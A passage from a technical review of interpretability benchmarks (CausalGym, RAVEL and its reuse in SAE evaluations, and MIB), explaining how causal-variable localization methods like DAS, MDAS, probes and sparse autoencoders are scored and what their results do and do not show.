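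The score also excludes every word except the two being compared. Probabilities of 0.001 for "is" and 0.004 for "are" would again give 4.38, even though the model would almost always continue with some other word.

### Seven ways to choose a direction

Every method in the main comparison uses the same intervention, which swaps one coordinate:

$$\hat h = h_b + \big(a^{\top}h_c - a^{\top}h_b\big)\,a.$$

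Here *a* is a unit vector, and the formula is the DAS intervention with *k* = 1. The methods differ only in how they choose *a*, so none of them requires tuning the number of directions or selecting features in a second step. Arora and colleagues argue that one direction should be enough for a variable with two values if models store concepts along straight lines in their hidden vectors.

Four of the methods use labels: DAS, a linear probe, difference in means and linear discriminant analysis (LDA). The probe's weights serve as its direction. Difference in means subtracts the average hidden vector of one class of prompt from that of the other. LDA multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions in which vectors of the same class vary a lot.

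PCA and *k*-means don't use labels. PCA takes the first principal component, while *k*-means splits the vectors into two clusters and subtracts one cluster's centre from the other's. The seventh method, a random direction, serves as a baseline. CausalGym didn't test masks or sparse autoencoders.

Some of these methods depend heavily on their settings. Arora and colleagues tuned DAS, the probes and PCA on separate development data with the three smallest models. On the smallest, DAS scored 1.63 with the learning rate from earlier work and 3.91 with a rate five times as high. On the largest of the three, a penalty on large weights raised the probe's score from 1.72 to 2.70. For larger models, they ran two versions of the probe and reported the better one.

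### Models, splits and sites

Arora and colleagues tested Pythia models of nine sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Average accuracy on the tasks, where guessing would give 50%, rises from 62% for the smallest model to 89% for the largest.

Each task's training set starts with 200 pairs, and swapping the base and the counterfactual in each pair doubles this to 400 examples. The test set has 50 more pairs, doubled in the same way. If a test sentence has already appeared in training, the program draws a new pair. The public copy of the data, *causalgym* on Hugging Face, has 11,600 training rows and 2,900 rows each for validation and testing, or 400, 100 and 100 per task.

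This separation is fairly weak because the test sentences, though new combinations, use the same template and word lists as the training sentences. A direction that works only for the nouns in the template could score as well as one that works for plural subjects in general.

CausalGym also keeps the pairs that the model gets wrong. The 14-million-parameter model is below 60% accuracy on 15 of the 29 tasks, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model is below 60% on three. All of these tasks count towards the average.

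The sites are in the residual stream after each layer, at the last token of each region of the template. Using regions lets the program line up two prompts with different numbers of tokens. Each method learns a separate direction for every combination of layer and region. Its overall score takes the best region at each layer and then averages over the layers:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\ \max_{r\in R}\ \text{AvgOdds}(l, r),$$

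where AvgOdds is the mean log odds ratio over the test pairs. If a two-layer model had scores of 5 at the subject and 1 at the last word in the first layer, and of 2 and 4 in the second, its overall score would be (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5.

The reason for this rule is that information has to pass through every layer to affect the output, so a good method should find it somewhere in each one. Researchers also don't have to guess where the variable is. However, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) points out that the rule picks the best region on the same pairs that it scores, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. Each method also gets its own best region, so two methods' scores for the same layer may come from different words.

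### The ranking

DAS has the highest average score at every size. The table gives the overall log odds ratio, averaged over all 29 tasks, for five of the nine sizes.

| Method | 14M | 70M | 410M | 1B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 7.60 | 10.24 | 10.74 | 9.95 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 2.70 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Difference in means | 1.04 | 2.12 | 3.22 | 3.17 | 2.91 |
| *k*-means | 0.50 | 1.20 | 2.19 | 2.13 | 1.87 |
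| PCA | 0.48 | 1.16 | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.81 |
| LDA | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

At 6.9 billion parameters, the average log-odds score corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 21,000 for DAS and about 31 for the probe. Both shifts are large, and an accuracy score might well have shown a much smaller gap between the two methods.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code mixes up the two prompts' token positions, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected the code and re-ran it on five models, DAS still came first on those tasks. On the other ten tasks, the published scores at 6.9 billion parameters average 10.6 for DAS, 4.1 for both the probe and the difference in means, 3.2 for *k*-means, and 3.0 for PCA. The probe's tie with the difference in means makes its second place look less certain than it does in the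 full table.

LDA does only slightly better than a random direction, even though it uses labels. One likely reason is that it favours directions along which hidden vectors vary little. Such a direction can separate the classes well, but swapping the coordinate along it barely changes the vector.

DAS also scores well on tasks that the model can't do. In one of them, four embedded clauses separate a question word from its gap, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model is right 52% of the time. DAS scores 4.44 on this task, while no other method exceeds 0.33 and even full-vector patching reaches only 0.32. This makes it doubtful that DAS found a mechanism the model uses for the task.

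Arora and colleagues tested this weakness with control tasks, which replace the two next words with arbitrary ones, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". They define selectivity as the ordinary score minus the control score. At 6.9 billion parameters, selectivity is 3.79 for the probe, 2.85 for the difference in means and 2.48 for DAS. The probe is more selective than DAS at six of the nine model sizes, and they conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

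### How grammatical mechanisms arise during training

Pythia's developers also released copies of each model saved earlier in training. Arora and colleagues used these copies of the 1-billion-parameter model to track two tasks over training, measuring the effect of a swap at every layer and region.

The first task concerns "any", which normally needs a negation earlier in the sentence. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but the same sentence beginning with "The" takes "some" instead. In the fully trained model, the information about negation moves from the first word to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones.

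This route developed in stages. At training step 1,000, swaps at the first word had an effect in nearly all layers, and swaps at the final verb also had an effect. By step 2,000, "has" had become important in the middle layers, and the effect at the first word was now limited to the early layers. By step 3,000, "that" was also part of the route.

In the other task, the sentence "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of" must continue with a word such as "him". If "who" replaces "that", the sentence can end after "of". At step 2,000, the effect appeared at "that" or "who", at the following "the", and at the final word. It appeared at the main verb only after step 10,000.

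In both cases, the model first learned to move the information directly to where it was needed and later added intermediate stops. Arora and colleagues describe this as learning in discrete stages rather than gradually. The evidence is stronger for the order of the stages than for their abruptness. The stages in the first task appear in snapshots 1,000 training steps apart, so a gradual change over a few hundred steps would also look sudden.

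DAS found effects even in the untrained model, so its maps alone would be weak evidence. But the probe's results largely matched them on which regions mattered most at each layer, and the code fault doesn't affect either task. Tanyel and Ayvaz also rebuilt the map of the "any" task with full-vector patching, for the fully trained model but not for earlier stages of training. They found the largest effect at the first word in layers 0 to 3, at "that" in layer 4, at "has" in layers 5 to 8 and at "landed" from layer 9 on, which matches the published route.

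### What the design leaves untested

CausalGym doesn't test whether a swap disturbs other properties of the sentence. The two prompts differ only in the feature under study, and the score depends on the probabilities of only two words. A direction that encoded tense as well as the subject's number would not score lower for it, because both prompts have the same tense. Full-vector patching isn't penalized either. RAVEL addresses this with pairs that differ in several attributes at once.

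The pairs also can't separate the grammatical variable from the finished answer, the same problem Davies and colleagues had with masks. In the late layers, the best region may be the last word of the prompt, where the model may already have computed the answer "are".

Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that all the sentences are in English, all the models come from one family, and every method they ranked is restricted to a single direction. Variables with many values, such as the country a city is in, may need more than one direction.

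## RAVEL: separating the attributes of an entity

When a language model processes "Paris", it may store the city's country, continent and language in the same hidden vector. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether a method can change one of these attributes without changing the others. Huang and colleagues released it in early 2024, at about the same time as CausalGym. Each attribute is a causal variable, usually with many possible values, and the high-level causal model looks up the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

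### Entities, attributes and prompts

Huang and colleagues collected entities of five types from existing datasets and online sources. They then made a smaller version of this dataset for Llama2-7B, the model they tested.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates | Entities kept for Llama2-7B | Templates kept | Llama2-7B's accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 | 800 | 90 | 97.1% |
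| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 | 600 | 60 | 94.3% |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 | 600 | 40 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 | 400 | 40 | 94.3% |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 | 400 | 30 | 96.4% |

A city's attributes depend on one another to different degrees. The country determines the continent, but not the reverse. The time zone helps predict the country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are less correlated than either of these pairs, but their answers come from the same set of numbers. A method could therefore confuse two attributes because one follows from the other or because their answers look alike, and the data include both cases.

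An attribute prompt mentions an entity and asks for one of its attributes, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some imitate a data file, with the city's name in one field and an empty field for the continent. Some also start with worked examples, such as "Toronto is in Canada". An entity prompt mentions an entity without asking for any attribute. Huang and colleagues took the entity prompts from Wikipedia and give "Tokyo is a large city" as an example.

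The base input is always an attribute prompt, while the counterfactual input can be either an attribute prompt or a Wikipedia sentence. Wikipedia sentences are useful because they don't prompt the model for a particular answer. If inserting features from "Tokyo is a large city" into a prompt about Paris makes the model place Paris in Asia, those features carry information about Tokyo that the model retrieves even when the input doesn't call for it.

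The position of the swap also makes the test demanding. Huang and colleagues intervene at the last token of the entity's name. In "Paris is in the continent of", this token comes before the question, so its hidden vector is the same as in "Paris is in the country of". A swap there has to give the right result for both questions. (Worked examples weaken this, because they can reveal the question before the model reaches the name.)

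### Filtering and the two splits

To select prompts that Llama2-7B usually answers correctly, Huang and colleagues ranked entities by the model's accuracy across all templates, and templates by its accuracy across all entities, then kept the top of each list. Because this method does not filter out individual examples, the model still answers about 3% to 6% of the prompts incorrectly. The selection also limits the city results to 800 of 3,552 cities, presumably the better-known ones.

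When scoring the model's answers, Huang and colleagues accepted a latitude or longitude within 2 degrees of the true value and allowed some variation in how the model transcribed a pronunciation. They checked open-ended answers, such as verb definitions, by hand.

RAVEL splits its data 50/25/25 into training, development and test sets in two ways. The Entity split divides the entities and uses the same templates in all three sets. The Context split divides each attribute's templates and uses the same entities in all three.

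The Entity split tests whether a method has merely memorized the entities it trained on. A method with many trainable parameters might learn to turn Paris into Tokyo without finding anything that works for other cities. The Context split tests whether the result depends on the prompt's wording. A feature might change the continent when the prompt ends in "is in the continent of" but have no effect in the data-file format.

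Linear probes show why one split can't replace the other. On the Context split, probes at layer 7 were at least 99% accurate for all 23 attributes, including the past tense of verbs. For that attribute, their accuracy on unseen verbs was 0%. A probe trained on every verb can memorize their past tenses, and testing on new templates won't reveal this. Neither split combines a new entity with a new template, so RAVEL doesn't test both kinds of generalization at once.

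### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

RAVEL computes two versions of interchange intervention accuracy, depending on what the base prompt asks. Let Π_A be the features that a method has chosen for attribute *A*, and let *A*(*c*) be the value of *A* for the entity in prompt *c*. The set 𝒟_A contains the pairs whose base prompt asks for *A*. The Cause score is the share of these pairs where the swap changes the answer to the counterfactual entity's value:

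$$\text{Cause}(A)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_A|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}_A}\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_A\leftarrow c}(b)=A(c)\big\}.$$

The Iso score uses base prompts that ask for some other attribute *A*\*. The same swap should now leave the answer unchanged:

$$\text{Iso}(A)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{A^*}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}_{A^*}}\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_A\leftarrow c}(b)=A^*(b)\big\}.$$

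Here 𝒜 is the set of all attributes for that type of entity. The Disentangle score is the average of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle}(A)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A)+\text{Iso}(A)\big].$$

The score for an entity type is the average over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types.

Suppose the target is the continent, the counterfactual input is "Tokyo is a large city", and there are three base prompts about Paris. The table shows the scores for three possible swaps.

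| What the swap transfers | "Paris is in the continent of" | "People in Paris speak" | "Paris is in the country of" | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the city | Asia | Japanese | Japan | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Continent and country | Asia | French | Japan | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Continent only | Asia | French | France | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first row shows full-vector patching at its most effective. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that it should fail on RAVEL's pairs because the other attributes must not change.

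The last row describes a nonexistent case, a French city in Asia. To pass, the model has to store the continent separately from the country. If it stored only the country at this site and worked out the continent in a later layer, any swap that changed the country would change the continent too. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible for some attributes. They treat evidence that two attributes can't be separated as a finding about how the model organizes its knowledge.

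Because Iso is an average, it can be high even when a method completely fails to separate one pair of attributes. A city has five attributes besides its country. If a country feature always changed the language too but never changed the other four, its Iso would be 80 and its Disentangle score could reach 90.

### Training for isolation: MDAS and MDBM

The loss of ordinary DAS rewards Cause and ignores Iso. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds a loss for the other attributes:

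$$\mathcal{L}(A)=\text{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_A\leftarrow c}(b),\,A(c)\big)+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\text{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_A\leftarrow c}(b^*),\,A^*(b^*)\big).$$

The prompt *b* asks for the target attribute, and each *b*\* asks for one of the others.

In the continent example, suppose that language and country are the only other attributes, and that after a swap the model gives "Asia" a probability of 80%, "French" 50% and "France" 10%. The first term is 0.22. The losses for the other two attributes are 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.50, so the total is 1.72. Ordinary DAS minimizes only the first term, which is already low, so training would change its directions little. Because MDAS minimizes the total, it would turn the directions away from whatever is changing the country.

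Multi-task DBM (MDBM) applies the same loss to an on-off mask over the entries of the hidden vector. Huang and colleagues found that MDBM generally worked better without a penalty on the number of selected entries. The multi-task loss already discourages selecting unnecessary entries, since swapping them can disturb other attributes.

### Results on Llama2-7B

The Disentangle scores below are the published ones. The Cause and Iso scores are averages of the published scores for the five entity types. Scores by entity type aren't available for full-vector patching.

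| Method | Entity: Cause | Entity: Iso | Entity: Disentangle | Context: Cause | Context: Iso | Context: Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector patching | – | – | 40.5 | – | – | 39.5 |
| PCA | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 53.8 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe (RLAP) | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 45.5 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 49.8 |
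| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| MDBM | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| MDAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

MDAS scores highest on both splits, followed by DAS. On the Entity split, the four methods that train on swaps rank highest. Full-vector patching, PCA, SAEs and the adversarial probe all score below 50 on that split, where leaving the vector unchanged would give a score of about 50.

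MDAS ranks first because of its Iso score. On unseen entities, it changes the target attribute in only about a third of the pairs, but it leaves the other attributes unchanged 88% of the time. If Cause were the only score, PCA would rank first on the Entity split and MDAS second to last among the methods with a published breakdown.

The equal weighting of the two scores therefore affects the ranking. With the features behind this table, DAS would overtake MDAS if Cause made up more than about 60% of the score on the Entity split, or about 68% on the Context split. These thresholds are rough, because Huang and colleagues chose each method's settings for the equal weighting, and another weighting would have favoured other settings.

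The right weighting of the two scores depends on the purpose. Both are relevant to whether a model stores the continent separately from everything else, but someone who wants to edit a fact reliably might not accept a method that usually fails to change it.

The number of features swapped has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues swapped between about 1% and about 50% of the available features and found that swapping more generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. MDAS reached high Disentangle scores with about 4% of the vector's dimensions.

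The averages also combine very different results for different entity types. On unseen verbs, the MDAS feature for the past tense changes almost nothing (Cause 1.2, Iso 88.4), while the DAS feature changes almost everything (Cause 92.0, Iso 11.9), yet their Disentangle scores are 44.8 and 52.0. Neither feature isolates the past tense, probably because the model stores the verb's identity and computes both the past tense and the third-person singular from it. On verbs as a whole, MDAS scores slightly below DAS on the Entity split (49.5 against 51.8) and about the same on the Context split.

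Every method does poorly on the birth years of Nobel laureates. The highest Cause score is 2.3 on unseen laureates and only 12.3 on the Context split, where the methods were trained on the same people. PCA does no better than the rest, although it swaps a large part of the vector, and the model usually answers these prompts correctly. The problem may therefore lie more with the intervention site than with the features.

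### Pairs that stay entangled

For cities, Huang and colleagues measured how often a feature found for one attribute also changes each of the others. When they swapped the DAS feature for the continent, the time zone changed 62% of the time. Features for any city attribute tended to change the continent and the time zone as well. This is partly due to the format of the answers, since most time zones in the data begin with a continent's name, as in "Asia/Kolkata" or "Europe/Moscow".

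MDAS removes most of these side effects, but country and language remain difficult to separate, as do latitude and longitude. These pairs are difficult for all five supervised methods, even though the methods have different training objectives. Language and continent, however, can be separated.

Country and language go together, as expected, since one usually predicts the other. It is more puzzling that latitude and longitude also go together, because they are only weakly related. Huang and colleagues call such side effects "seemingly unavoidable", but all five methods intervene at the same token and look for either a set of entries or a linear subspace. Their agreement is therefore decent evidence about what these methods can separate at that site, but weaker evidence about the model as a whole.

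When two attributes can't be separated, the training objective determines which error a method makes. On the Context split, the DAS feature for language changes the language in 54% of pairs and has an Iso of 27.7. The MDAS feature changes it in 20% of pairs and has an Iso of 90.3. MDAS avoids most of the side effects by usually leaving the language unchanged.

Separation also depends on the layer. Huang and colleagues tracked how well MDAS isolated a city's country across the model's layers, using the Entity split. Cause was low in the early layers, because the features didn't work for unseen cities, and fairly high from layer 8. Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. They conclude that the model gradually separates a city's attributes as it processes the name.

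### The choice of token, layer and objective

Huang and colleagues searched only the last token of the entity's name. They reasoned that earlier tokens can't contain the whole name, so the last one probably gathers the information. They present this as a simplification for setting baselines and expect the best methods to use other tokens too. When a name has several tokens, some of the model's information about the entity may stay at the earlier ones, where a swap at the last token can't change it.

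*HyperDAS* (2025) addresses this by training a second network to pick the token positions as well as the features. It reports the best RAVEL results on Llama3-8B, but also discusses the risk that such a powerful method adds new information to the model instead of finding what is there. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which studies the language attribute of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, still uses the simpler method of taking its vectors from the final token of the name.

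Huang and colleagues give two accounts of how they chose the layer. In the main text, they write that they evaluated each method at every layer and reported the highest score on the test splits. This would make the scores somewhat optimistic, especially for methods whose results vary a lot between layers. In the appendix, they write that they tuned the settings on the development set and ran the test once, using layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types.

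The procedure in the appendix is cleaner, but it uses layer 16 for every method, the layer where the MDAS feature for country did best. Another method might have done better at a different layer. Each score also comes from a single run, so it is hard to tell whether a gap as small as the one between DBM and MDBM on the Entity split (52.2 against 53.7) is more than chance.

MDAS has a further advantage because its loss closely matches the score. The loss's two terms correspond to Cause and Iso and have the same equal weights. Held-out data limit this advantage, because MDAS still has to find directions that work for new entities or new templates. But ranking first doesn't by itself show that MDAS describes the model more faithfully than a method such as a probe, which isn't trained for this score.

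A fairer comparison is between MDAS and MDBM, which train on the same pairs with the same objective. MDAS leads by 6.4 points on the Entity split and 11.7 on the Context split. On the Entity split, the multi-task loss also improves DAS by 3.6 points but DBM by only 1.5. Both results suggest that the attributes don't line up with individual entries of the hidden vector. However, MDAS with 512 directions trains about 2.1 million parameters, while MDBM's mask has 4,096.

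### Reusing RAVEL to grade sparse autoencoders

Two later projects used RAVEL's data to test SAEs. Both selected the features with a trained mask instead of RAVEL's linear classifier, which gives a better idea of what the SAEs themselves contribute. (MIB also includes a version of the city data, with a test set in which half of the pairs query the intervened attribute, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes it.)

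Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used a much smaller task. They kept 40 cities whose names are a single token and whose country and continent GPT-2 small knows. Because the model is weak, they put five worked examples before each question. A method had to change the model's answer about a city's country without changing its answer about the continent, or the reverse.

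They compared four public SAEs with a lower reference point, the raw entries of the hidden vector (which they call neurons), and an upper one, DAS, which learned its directions for this task. In every case, a DBM mask determined which features to swap, and training used both questions that the swap should affect and questions that it shouldn't. The score is RAVEL's Disentangle score with only two attributes.

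The table gives the scores at the two layers with full reported results. The Apollo SAEs were trained end to end, meaning their loss also penalizes changes in the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. The second Apollo version is also trained to preserve the vectors in later layers.

| Features | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
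|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end with later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only the OpenAI SAE matches the neurons and that no SAE comes close to DAS. At layer 1, the OpenAI SAE scores one or two points higher than the neurons, but each test set has only about 320 pairs, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

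The neurons' scores of 71 to 73 overstate how well they separate the attributes. At layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country and 12% to change the continent, which is close to swapping all of them in one case and none in the other. When the mask targeted the continent, the model gave the correct continent only 48% of the time. The 1,600 examples for each target correspond to all ordered pairs of the 40 cities. Some of the 48% probably comes from pairs on the same continent, where the continent doesn't need to change.

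Chaudhary and Geiger also measured how many of the model's correct answers remained when they replaced the hidden vector with an SAE's reconstruction, without swapping anything. At layer 1, the OpenAI SAE preserved about 95% of them, and the Bloom SAE about half. A poor reconstruction can therefore explain part of a low score, as in the original RAVEL results. Reconstruction by the second Apollo SAE left almost no correct answers at layer 1, but with swaps through the same SAE, the model gave the expected country 86% of the time when the country was the target. These results are hard to reconcile, and one of the two measurements may be wrong.

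The data split makes this an easier test than the original RAVEL. Chaudhary and Geiger divided the pairs at random, so the same cities and prompts appear in training and testing. They did this to give the SAEs "the best chance at success". The random split probably helped DAS too, perhaps more than it helped the SAEs, because DAS learned both its directions and its mask from those cities. The 20-point gap may therefore be smaller on unseen cities.

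### RAVEL in SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made RAVEL one of eight measures in a test suite for SAEs. They used it more to compare SAE designs than to compare SAEs with other methods. The suite covers over 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

Their version of RAVEL covers cities (with country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (with country of birth, field and gender). They keep the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate. Following Chaudhary and Geiger, they replace the linear classifier with an MDBM mask over the SAE's features. They train the mask on 7,000 examples, half for Cause and half for Iso, and compute the score on 3,000 others. They don't describe a split by entity or by template, so the score may be a poor measure of performance on unseen entities. As in the original,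 swaps take place only at the last token of the name.

In other parts of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the swap. For RAVEL, they left it out, as Huang and colleagues had done, because adding it back often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02 and also lowered the Cause score. The drop makes sense, because the error comes from the base input.

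For comparison, jointly training DAS directions and a mask with the multi-task loss gave a Disentangle score of 0.87. This took 10 passes over the data, versus 2 for the SAE masks, because there were more parameters to train.

Among SAEs with 40 to 200 active features per vector, Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL. Their training encourages them to learn coarse and fine concepts at the same time. They reconstruct the hidden vector slightly less well than some other designs, so they would have ranked lower if judged only by reconstruction. The original ReLU design did worst on RAVEL.

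RAVEL scores also rose with the number of active features and were highest above 400, well beyond the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an SAE with few active features has to combine several concepts in one feature. Scores may also rise because the mask has more features to select from. In that case, SAEs would score higher partly for being less sparse, although sparsity is meant to make their features easier to interpret.

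Karvonen and colleagues also point out that changing a few important features can be enough to change the model's answer, even if the concept is spread over many. A high RAVEL score therefore doesn't show that the selected features contain everything the model stores about the attribute. To address this problem, they designed two other measures in the suite that set features to zero, which removes a concept only if the selected features include all of it.

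*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) used SAEBench to test SAEs trained in the same general way as the Apollo SAEs. These SAEs scored notably lower on RAVEL than ordinarily trained SAEs, though they preserved the model's predictions about equally well. This agrees with the Apollo SAEs' weak results in GPT-2 small. A short final round of end-to-end training raised the RAVEL scores of ReLU-based SAEs but lowered those of another common type.

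In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the RAVEL evaluation five times on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The Disentangle score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so a difference of 0.004 between two single runs is reliable. The Cause score averaged 0.676 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so two single runs must differ by 0.075 for the difference to be reliable.

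The average of Cause and Iso varies much less across runs than Cause alone, so Iso must fall by nearly as much as Cause rises. Different runs seem to find masks that swap a little more or a little less, with almost no effect on the combined score. Huang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the number of features.

Retraining the SAE changes the score more than repeating the evaluation does. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a mean of 0.717 for one kind of SAE on the same model, with a standard deviation of 0.009 over five training runs. A gap of 0.01 between two designs could therefore be due to chance variation between training runs, even though the evaluation is precise enough to detect it.

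Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. The Disentangle score was one of only 7 measures out of 34 that distinguished the variants better than chance. By the Cause score alone, a different variant came out best for each of the three training seeds. Chanin checked some of the other SAEBench measures against artificial data whose true features are known, but couldn't include RAVEL because it requires intervening on a real language model.

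## How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark is built

CausalGym covers grammar, and RAVEL covers facts about cities, people and other entities. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues presented at ICML in July 2025, adds quantities that a model must compute from the prompt, such as the carry in a sum or the position of the right option in a list. It also includes a reduced version of RAVEL. The baselines are full-vector patching, DAS, the DBM masks described above, and SAEs. The SAE results cover only Gemma and Llama, the two model families with public SAE collections.

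MIB also has a track for circuits, the parts of a model's network of components and connections that carry out a task. A circuit-finding method ranks the connections by importance. The evaluation then keeps only the top-ranked connections, at nine sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the total, and gives all the others their values from a counterfactual prompt. One score measures how well the reduced model does the task across these sizes, and another measures how closely it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer, with six layers and four heads per layer, to solve one task through a circuit they had specified in advance, so they can check a method's answer against the known circuit.

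The causal variable track has no such model. Nobody knows for certain which variables its language models contain, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not implement the hypothesized algorithms exactly as described.

### Tasks and models

Mueller and colleagues chose arithmetic and indirect object identification because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the two multiple-choice tasks because researchers had studied them less.

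| Task | Variables to locate | What the counterfactual prompt changes | Models with baseline scores | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA (questions about colours) | Position of the right option; its letter | Position, letters, or both | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 | IIA |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | Position of the right option; its letter | Position, letters, or both | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | IIA |
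| Two-digit addition | Carry | All digits at random, or the ones digits so that the carry differs | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | IIA |
| RAVEL cities | Country; continent; language | The city and the question, or the whole text | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | IIA |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Which name is the subject; whether it comes first or second | The order of the names, the subject, or both | GPT-2 small | Mean squared error |

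Researchers can look for a task's causal variables in a model only if the model performs the task well, which limits the possible pairings of models and tasks. GPT-2 small answers 30% of the MCQA questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen-2.5 can answer ARC Easy questions when the options have their usual letters, but its accuracy falls to 26% when random letters replace them, which may be why it has no baseline scores on ARC Easy.

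All four models are small and old by the standards of 2026. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has about 124 million parameters. The other three date from 2024 and have about 0.5 billion (Qwen), 2 billion (Gemma) and 8 billion parameters (Llama). They were small even then, since Llama-3.1 also came in a version with 405 billion parameters. All four answer immediately, whereas leading models now often write out long reasoning first. MIB's results therefore concern variables that a model computes without writing out intermediate steps.

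### Multiple choice: position and letter

A typical MCQA prompt reads "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?", followed by four lettered colours. The model only has to find "pink" in the list and answer with its letter, which requires no knowledge of salmon. Mueller and colleagues extended an existing dataset of such questions with 102 more about objects with a typical colour, and drew three wrong colours at random for each. ARC Easy uses real school science questions, such as how a tiger gets its stripes, in the same format.

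For both tasks, the hypothesized algorithm described above finds the position of the right option (1 to 4) and then looks up its letter. Mueller and colleagues call the position the ordering variable and the letter the answer token. Their causal model focuses on how the position leads to the letter. It uses a lookup table to identify the right option and doesn't specify how the language model recognizes it.

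For example, the base prompt for the salmon question lists the options as A for gray, B for black, C for white and D for pink, so the answer is D. Three kinds of counterfactual prompt repeat the question with a different list of options.

| What changes | Options in the counterfactual prompt | Its own answer | Expected output when swapping the ordering variable | Expected output when swapping the answer token |
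|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A gray, B black, C pink, D white | C | C | C |
| Letters | E gray, Z black, F white, L pink | L | D | L |
| Position and letters | E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | F | C | F |

When both the position and the letters change, the correct option in the counterfactual is third and has the letter F. Swapping the ordering variable sets the position to 3, and the algorithm looks up the third letter in the base prompt's list, which is C. Swapping the answer token overwrites the letter, so the output is F, even though the base prompt has no option F.

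When only the position changes, the expected output is C for both variables, so this pair cannot distinguish a feature that holds the position from one that holds the answer token. The other two pairs can, but the pair with new letters is a weak test of the ordering variable. Pink is still fourth, so the expected output is D, which is also the ordinary answer to the base prompt. An intervention on a useless feature would therefore pass.

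Only pairs in which both the position and the letters change test the ordering variable. In these pairs, the model outputs D without intervention and F if the counterfactual's finished answer is copied in, while the expected output is C. No pair tests the answer token this way, because its expected output is always the counterfactual's own answer. A method can therefore pass every pair by copying the whole vector at a site where the model has already computed the letter.

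Mueller and colleagues write in the main text that they use all three kinds of pairs, but in the appendix they write that they tested the ordering variable on pairs that change only the position, and the answer token on pairs that change only the letter. The reported scores fit the main text better. On pairs that change only the position, patching the whole vector at the end of the last layer would copy the answer C and score 100%, but the best full-vector score for the ordering variable in Gemma is 77%.

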